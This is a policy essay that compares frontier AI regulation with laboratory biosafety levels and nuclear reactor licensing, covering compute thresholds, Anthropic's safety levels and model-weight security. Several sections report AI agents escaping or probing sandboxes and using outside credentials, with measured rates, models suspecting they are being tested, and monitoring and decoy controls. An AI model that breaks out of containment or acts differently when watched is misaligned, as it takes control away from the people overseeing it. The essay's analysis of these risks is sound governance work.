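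In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with little computation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. A company that has trained one model above the threshold could use it to produce others that fall below the threshold.

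A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models, and it also covers more ordinary ones as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A single training run using all of that capacity at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

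Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that models above the EU's threshold are presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models has to rise as they grow, but one meant to cover every model that could help somebody build a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The thresholds in proposed international agreements vary widely. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one proposal would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and two others only above 10^27.

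### Computation spent after training

A compute threshold also assumes that training determines what a model can do. This became less true in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it can use more computation on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to a decision to use a smaller model and concentrate on the later stages of training.

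*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's threshold, the US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, and found that none imposed duties based on how much computation a model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A developer can also stay below a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Those methods still require some training, but running a model for longer requires none, so a count of training FLOP does not include it.

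The problem is probably worse for internal use. A developer that owns a large data centre can run its model for longer on each task, or run more copies at once, than most customers would pay for. The same weights may therefore be more capable inside the company than outside.

One response would be to add a second threshold for the computation a company uses to run its models. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that this would be a poor measure too, at least for the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In Tadepalli's model, extra computation provides more automated researchers, but the tasks that AI cannot yet do soon hold back their work, so running more copies of a weak model does not make up for its limits. A trigger for this risk would have to depend on both what the model can do and how much the company runs it. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by having signatories run lighter evaluations.

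### How a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Training compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines how rules based on proxies fail. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. An imperfect proxy can therefore be worth having, but it fails when technology changes so much that it no longer serves the rule's purpose.

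The Audio Home Recording Act, a US law on music copying, was obsolete less than six years after it passed. Congress passed it in 1992, when it expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and the Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players, which copied music from hard drives, came out later, and a court held that the Act did not cover them.

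The closest precedent for compute thresholds is a limit on exports of supercomputers. According to LawAI, the United States restricted these exports in 1991 to keep supercomputers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the government raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link many cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so limiting the speed of individual machines was no longer effective. The government still kept this type of limit until 2006.

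The supercomputer limit failed in two ways, and compute thresholds are vulnerable to both. First, machines got faster, which regulators dealt with by raising the limit. Second, machines could be linked into clusters, and raising the limit couldn't fix that because it no longer measured the right thing. Similarly, a regulator could adjust a FLOP threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a count of training operations still wouldn't measure the work a model does after training.

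LawAI recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and let agencies update the proxy quickly. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of a utilization facility already does some of this. The EU's AI Act likewise lets the European Commission amend its threshold without new legislation. Updating the proxy quickly enough is the harder requirement. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold reviewed every two years, as the select agent list is, would be off by a factor of nine by the next review, or by a factor of a hundred if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

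US agencies can move faster than that. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with modified chips that complied with the rule. A year later the department announced a rule restricting the modified chips too, and it took effect in less than a week. But until then, Nvidia had been free to sell them to China.

Lawmakers could also use broad principles instead of precise numbers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI law begin mostly with such principles, which adapt better than specific rules but take more resources to enforce. This approach suits a developer's duties better than the test for whether the law applies, because a company can work out with its regulator what "adequate security" means only once it knows that it is regulated.

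### Capability tests as a trigger

The most direct solution is to drop the proxy and regulate models that have dangerous capabilities. Developers already use capability triggers voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release. Such a trigger would not become outdated as training became cheaper, and it could take account of a model's tools and thinking time.

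However, a capability test cannot determine whether a training run needs strong security from its first day, because the model does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while training is under way. Reviewers of gain-of-function research have a similar difficulty, because they must judge an experiment by what it might produce.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A chemical company gains little by refusing to weigh its chlorine, since an inspector can weigh it, but if an AI developer avoids testing its model for hacking ability, an inspector would need a long and difficult investigation to measure that ability.

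Both problems become smaller if developers have to test once they pass a compute threshold, and what happens next depends on the results. The California report similarly suggests that compute thresholds may work best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who need closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute as the main trigger but would use capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. Compulsory tests prevent developers from choosing not to check what their models can do, although a developer could still run the tests carelessly.

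The AI Act already allows for both. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model, even though it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Its argument rests on Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is useful for covering efficient models, but somebody must first notice the model and make the case, which is difficult if the model has never been used outside the company.

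### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Financial regulation often works this way, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

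This fits internal use well. A developer would know before the year began whether the law covered it, and would stay covered no matter how it trained its models or divided computation between training and use. Regulators would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which is a serious problem for internal systems. A developer could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Small companies would be exempt.

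A developer might try to evade the rule by splitting its spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as in banking and labour law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing, and chemical law similarly treats connected tanks as one.

Their proposal works less well for dangerous abilities that spread to smaller companies, as they acknowledge. A dollar threshold becomes outdated as a measure of a fixed danger even faster than a compute threshold, because chips get cheaper while training gets more efficient. Suppose again that efficiency improves threefold a year, and that chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year. Training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years. Spending is a reasonable way to find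 the companies most likely to produce new and poorly understood dangers, but a spending threshold is likely to miss many of those who can later reproduce the same dangers for less money.

The California report called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The state's legislature then combined the two approaches. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by its training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, including those on internal use, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step. The revenue test spares small firms, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no sales from the duties on internal use, even though the start-up may be using its model only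 internally.

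## Containment levels and their AI counterparts

Once a law covers a laboratory, somebody has to decide how much protection each piece of work needs. Holding a yeast experiment to the standards for ebolavirus would waste money, while too little protection for ebolavirus work could kill people. Biologists use four biosafety levels to match protection to danger. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its own models in 2023 and gave up part of it in 2026.

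### How a laboratory assigns a level

The standard American reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2020. The manual recommends a containment level for many known organisms, but only as a starting point. Its core principle is, in CDC's words, "protocol-driven risk assessment", because no single document could list every combination of organism and experiment.

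Scientists begin the assessment by considering how easily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The route of transmission matters a lot because a virus that infects people only through a needle wound mainly threatens the person holding the needle, while one that travels through the air can infect everyone in the room. The NIH uses similar criteria to sort organisms into four risk groups. Organisms in Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in Group 4 usually cause serious or fatal disease, for which there is usually no treatment.

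The containment level also depends on the procedure. Spinning a tube in a centrifuge or grinding up tissue can throw fine droplets into the air, and infected animals can bite. A laboratory can test blood that contains HIV at BSL-2, but should move to BSL-3 to grow the virus in large, concentrated quantities. In the process described in training slides from the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, scientists choose an initial level based on the organism, examine the hazards of the procedure, and then set a final level with any extra precautions. The laboratory also checks its staff's skills and the condition of its safety equipment, and has knowledgeable people review the plan.

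### What the four levels require

Each level adds to the precautions of the level below it.

| Level | Typical organism | Practices | Equipment and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, no food or drink, no pipetting by mouth | Open bench, sink, door |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Training with pathogens, restricted entry during work, warning signs, care with needles | Safety cabinet for work that creates droplets, eyewash, means of sterilising waste |
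| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled entry, health checks for staff, all open work inside a cabinet | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, sealed surfaces |
| BSL-4 | Ebolavirus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Isolated zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, treatment of liquid waste |

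Much of the protection at the upper levels comes from air pressure. Fans keep the pressure in a BSL-3 laboratory lower than in the corridor, so when somebody opens a door, air flows in and droplets tend to stay inside. The pressure inside a BSL-4 suit is higher than in the room, so a small tear blows air out instead of letting the virus in. Because neither measure depends on which virus is present, a well-built laboratory can hold organisms its designers had never heard of.

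### Unknown organisms and WHO's change of method

A laboratory sometimes has to choose a level before anyone knows how dangerous an organism is, and CDC generally starts with a high one. If a new organism is closely related to one that needs BSL-4, scientists must keep it at BSL-4 until they have enough data to justify a different level. In early 2020, when little was known about SARS-CoV-2, CDC advised laboratories to grow the virus only at BSL-3 but allowed routine tests on patients' samples at BSL-2.

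Later that year, the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped organising its own manual around fixed levels. Earlier editions had described risk groups for organisms alongside biosafety levels for laboratories. In a draft of the fourth edition, WHO explained that this had led to the misconception that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level, when the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. The new manual has core requirements for all laboratories, "heightened control measures" that a laboratory selects according to its own risk assessment, and maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

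This lets a small hospital laboratory spend money on the precautions that matter for its work instead of on a whole BSL-3 building. But it makes outside checks harder, because an inspector can see whether a room has two sets of doors, while judging a risk assessment takes expertise and is open to dispute. Many countries still use the four levels in their own rules.

### Where the levels are legally binding

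The American manual is advisory, though CDC acknowledges that some people use it as a regulation. Legal force comes from other sources. An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the NIH's containment guidelines for all such research, including projects that others fund, or risk losing the money. Under the select agent regulation, laboratories should consider CDC's manual when they write their biosafety plans. A private company that works with an unlisted organism and takes no federal money may face little federal law specifically about containment.

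European law has fewer gaps of this kind. The EU's directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms sorts activities into four classes, each with its own containment measures. A laboratory must notify the authorities, and it needs their consent before it starts work in the top two classes. A separate directive protects workers from pathogens, including natural ones. Britain has equivalent regulations, and breaking them is a criminal offence.

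The American arrangement would do little to regulate frontier AI, because the leading developers don't depend on research grants. A government could attach similar terms to its contracts with AI companies, but a company could decline the contract and train its model anyway. Containment levels for AI would have to be set by statute to bind every developer.

### Laboratory infections and escapes

The microbiologists Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin produced the best-known count of laboratory infections by combining questionnaires to laboratories with published and unpublished reports. Their total was 4,079 infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, according to the fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Harding and Byers searched the world literature for the following twenty years and found another 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths.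 A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* by Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories between 2000 and 2021.

Laboratories may have become safer, but the falling totals do not show it. Blacksell and colleagues relied on journal articles and media reports rather than their own questionnaires. Nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens in each period, so it is impossible to calculate an infection rate. The count of 309 infections also excludes the more than 10,000 people in Lanzhou, China, who caught brucellosis after a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant in 2019 and released the bacteria in its exhaust.

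All these counts are too low. Many laboratories chose not to report infections, and few tested healthy staff for symptomless infections. In more than 80% of the cases that Pike and Sulkin collected, nobody could identify a particular accident. The worker had only handled the organism or been near someone who did. AI developers have records that biologists lack, but they can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and was not found until August.

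The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright site in southern England is unusually well documented. Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, and on 3 August officials confirmed it on a farm a few miles from the site. Genetic tests matched the virus to a strain from a 1967 outbreak. That strain no longer circulated in animals, but a government-funded research institute at Pirbright was using it, and so was Merial, a company there that grew thousands of litres of it to make vaccine. Both worked under the strictest British containment category for animal diseases.

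The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the probable route. Merial treated its liquid waste with acid, which may have left some virus alive, and sent it down an underground drain to a treatment plant run by the institute, where caustic soda should have killed any that survived. But the drain was old and had cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July probably washed live virus into the surrounding soil, where builders were working, and their vehicles carried mud along the road past the farm. People at the site had known for years that the drain needed work, but the organisations involved had not settled who would pay. The disease reached eight farms and other premises before it died out.

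The virus most likely escaped through a pipe between two organisations, each of which had its own precautions. Investigators found no evidence that it had escaped through the laboratories' air filters. All four of Anthropic's incidents also involved a second organisation, because they happened in test environments that an outside partner had built.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, in September 2023. It loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASL) on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little practical help. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act autonomously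 to a limited degree. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally ranked models by danger and also specified the safeguards for each rank. Biologists keep the two apart, classifying organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. In October 2024 Anthropic made a similar separation, using "capability thresholds" to describe what a model could do and ASL to refer only to safeguards.

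Anthropic's policy applied to training as well as release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This is close to process regulation, except that Anthropic wrote the rules, judged its own compliance and could change the rules or its judgment.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Under a similar CDC rule, labs handle a new relative of a BSL-4 virus at BSL-4 until they have enough data to confirm or change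 its level.

But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, which weakens the argument.

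### What the 2026 revisions kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still uses the term ASL for the safeguards on existing models and commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It no longer sets out ASL-4 or any higher level. For future models, Anthropic found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. WHO moved away from fixed levels for a similar reason, but it was revising a method laboratories had used for decades, while Anthropic dropped its upper levels before anyone had used them.

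The larger change was to Anthropic's earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for instance if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

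GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. Honesty is valuable here, but Anthropic's argument is also a good case for legislation. A BSL-4 laboratory is not allowed to remove its air filters just because a rival abroad has none. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

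Existing AI law only partly fills the gap. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, but leaves most of the content to the developer. A company can therefore weaken its legal duty by loosening its framework. European containment law does not allow this, because the authorities set the minimum measures for each class of work.

Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve, including the version of Anthropic's policy that the 2026 rewrite replaced. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and eight described conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" tier, which requires safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release the model. Of the provisions METR quoted, this is one of the closest to a rule for a laboratory.

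### Security levels for model weights

Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents. Protection from thieves is a separate subject, biosecurity, with its own locks, inventories and background checks. AI has a separate scale for theft too. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

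| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's scale does not determine which models need which level, so a regulator would have to add that step. Anthropic's policy, for example, recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard that appears to fall short even of SL3 because it does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

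Anthropic proposes much stricter controls on insiders for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that no employee, including the chief executive and others with the highest level of access, be able to bypass the company's internal rules of use. It also plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

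The practical measures partly resemble those of a high-security laboratory. Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned in 2024 for ASL-3. Under these controls, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a physical security key, and the access is temporary. Researchers' ordinary tools work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait, which would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them.

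Such alarms matter because copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. Biologists have a milder version of this problem, since a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it also described limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, these limits make them slow to steal. At 10 megabits a second, for example, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a one-terabyte file. The delay gives the company time to notice a theft in progress, but the company cannot retrieve a copy that has already left.

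Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that the industry's current security is probably insufficient against attackers such as foreign states. Internal models may be well ahead of public ones in hacking, biology and AI research, which makes them attractive to steal. Acharya and Delaney want the industry to learn from the strict security practices of nuclear and biological research, and the US government to expand its evaluations of internal models and share intelligence with developers. They also consider rogue deployments and models that corrupt the training of their successors. Nuclear and biological security practices are less useful against these dangers than against theft, because uranium and viruses cannot deliberately undermine the measures that contain them.

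### Containing something that can plan

A virus can mutate but does not look for gaps in its containment, whereas a model working as an agent may do so if a gap would help it finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes a milder case, in which an outside tester saw the model use a weakness in its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to read files outside it.

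A software barrier that contained the last model may fail with the next one. The air pressure in a BSL-3 laboratory works equally well against every organism, so an engineer can check it periodically and rely on it between checks. A developer would have to retest its sandbox against each substantially stronger model, and the most informative test would use the strongest model available, which is also the riskiest.

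Physical separation is the closest AI counterpart to inward airflow, because a model on computers with no outside connection cannot hack its way onto the internet. It suits dangerous tests much better than everyday internal use, where the company wants the model to write code that other systems will run. A BSL-4 laboratory can do useful research while keeping every living particle inside, but an AI model is useful to its developer only if its output leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends reviewing code, dividing up access, and monitoring what models do inside the company.

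AI developers have one advantage over biologists, though. When a model gets out of a sandbox, its weights usually stay where they were, whereas a virus that escapes has itself left the lab. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* notes that the sandbox computer the model controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. The developer can stop such an escape by switching the model off, if somebody notices and the model has not also copied its weights.

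### Assigning a level before the model exists

A scientist can look up the recommended containment level for a known virus before a vial of it arrives, but a developer has no such reference for the model that a training run will produce. METR (2026) evaluated a working snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, so weights worth stealing existed about seven weeks before the model's release.

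Anthropic at first tried to manage this with a safety margin between the model it tested and the point at which danger might begin. Its 2023 policy set the margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise margin.

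A developer could apply the CDC's rule for unknown organisms without a precise forecast. It could begin each large training run under the safeguards needed for a model somewhat more dangerous than its last one, and relax them only if tests showed that this was safe. The burden of weight security would be manageable, since the developer needs to protect its existing models anyway. Restrictions on internal use would be more burdensome because they would delay work the company values, and the developer would be tempted to relax them early.

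Someone would also have to decide when the evidence justified a change of level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises how Anthropic makes this judgement. In one of the company's biology tests, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce submissions made with Mythos 5.2 if they had worked without it. The equivalent figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have changed the decision. Biosafety assessments also rely on judgement, but a laboratory can start from a published recommendation for a similar organism, and for much of the work done in Europe, a public authority can reject the laboratory's assessment.

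Biologists' practice of considering the procedure when they set containment is easier to apply to AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same weights can need different containment depending on what people do with them. Tests of hacking ability are usually run without a released model's safeguards, so they need stricter containment than ordinary office use. Giving each model a single level would ignore these differences, as would giving HIV a single level for all procedures.

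### What the sandbox figures measure

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large and suggests that developers can make a model much less inclined to use an opening it finds. The remaining rate would still matter if a company ran many agents under the same conditions. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of crossing the boundary, 22 attempts would give an even chance of at least one crossing. At Mythos 5's rate, two attempts would make a crossing more likely than not.

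But these percentages are not escape rates for ordinary work, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. The test measured how often a model used an available opening, not how often it could break out of a full-strength sandbox or whether it could steal its own weights. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour in real work may differ.

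In biological terms, the test examines the organism but not the laboratory's containment. Biologists sometimes lower containment for a weakened strain, but they first need evidence that the strain is stable. A cautious model may not be stable, because further training could make it less cautious. A developer that relaxed its sandbox because of a 3.1% result would need to repeat the test after each substantial round of training and restore the stronger sandbox during each test.

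## Permission to build and permission to operate

Containment rules govern how a laboratory works, but a private laboratory in the United States can often start without anyone's permission. By contrast, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can delay or stop it at several points between the first application and full power. A law on frontier AI could copy some of these checkpoints but would have to adapt them to models, which change far faster than reactors.

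### From application to full power

The NRC's oldest licensing route has two steps. It dates to 1956, when the NRC's predecessor issued the regulation known as Part 50, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. In the first step, a company applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report that describes the site, the planned reactor and the accidents it must withstand. The company can leave some of the design for later if it explains how it will settle the remaining safety questions. NRC engineers review the report, a standing committee of independent experts gives its opinion, and the agency holds a hearing. If the NRC grants the permit, the company can start building.

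While building the plant, the company applies for an operating licence. Its final safety analysis report describes the finished design, how staff will run the plant and what they will do in an emergency. The company cannot put fuel in the reactor until it has this licence.

Until then the plant cannot have a nuclear accident. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. More dangerous substances build up after the chain reaction starts, and they keep giving off heat after it stops. Operators therefore increase the power in steps. They usually test the reactor first at up to 5% of full power, when it has produced little dangerous material, and then pause at levels such as 25%, 50% and 75%. At each level they compare the plant's behaviour with the predictions in the safety analysis before going higher.

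The two-step route carries a large financial risk because a company can finish a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was essentially complete by 1984, and the NRC allowed low-power tests there in 1985. But local authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan. By the time the NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant. The plant cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation.

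### Combined licences, Part 53 and research reactors

In 1989 the NRC created a second route, Part 52, which offers a combined licence. The company submits a nearly final design, and the NRC approves construction and operation together before major building starts. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed them. The NRC can also certify a standard design or approve a site in advance, so later applicants don't have to argue the same points again.

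Only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have opened by this route. Their owners applied for licences in March 2008 and received them in February 2012. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that Vogtle 3 had met its criteria. Operators loaded fuel that October, started the chain reaction in March 2023 and began commercial operation in July.

A combined licence makes a late refusal less likely, but it ties the builder to the approved design. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that the reinforcing steel for Vogtle's foundation did not match the design in the licence. The company needed an amendment before it could pour the concrete.

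The newest route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the other two, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC says it wrote the older rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with another design had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it. Part 53 sets requirements that any type of reactor can meet. It changes what applicants must show more than when they must apply, because they can still choose between separate permits and a combined licence.

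Research reactors are regulated more lightly than power reactors. The Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security. The United States has about 30 research and test reactors, and the largest produces 20 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 for a commercial reactor. The smaller ones don't need the hearing that is compulsory before a power reactor gets a construction permit. But every research reactor needs a licence, and accidents do happen. In 2021, staff at a government test reactor in Maryland failed to latch a fuel element properly, and it overheated and partly melted.

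Low power justifies much of this leniency, because a small reactor does not hold as much dangerous material. The EU AI Act's research exemptions, by contrast, depend on the purpose of the work and set no limit on how capable the model can be.

### Which changes an operator may make alone

A plant runs for decades, and its operator constantly replaces parts and revises procedures. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines which of these changes need the NRC's approval. The operator can go ahead alone if the change does not alter the technical specifications in its licence and stays clear of eight criteria, which fall into four groups:

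- The change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either.
- It could lead to a new type of accident, or to a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed.
- It would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- It would depart from the method of calculation in the safety analysis report.

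Swapping a worn pump for an equivalent one would normally pass. Replacing several independent analogue controls with a single software system might not, because one bug could disable every control at once. The operator makes this judgement itself, keeps a written evaluation, and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

The San Onofre plant in California is the best-known case of the judgement going badly. Its operator installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011, and concluded that the design changes did not need the NRC's approval beforehand. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked. Inspections found unusual wear in thousands of other tubes, and neither reactor ran again. People still dispute whether the operator should have asked for approval, but the case shows how an operator can treat a major redesign as a simple replacement of parts.

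### The 18-month limit and other US reforms

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gives the NRC 18 months to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. The NRC must recover about 100% of its budget, with some exclusions, from the companies it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It normally bills reviews by the hour. To enforce the deadlines, the order requires fixed caps on those fees, which took effect on 17 August 2026, so a slow review now costs the agency money as well as the applicant.

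Other changes shorten particular steps. Hearings on contested applications used to start after the staff had finished their technical review, and often took years. A rule from October 2026 starts them as soon as the agency accepts that there is an issue to argue about. The NRC expects most hearings to finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A November rule limits the independent expert committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC has also made it easier for applicants to rely on safety reviews that the Departments of Energy and War have done for demonstration reactors.

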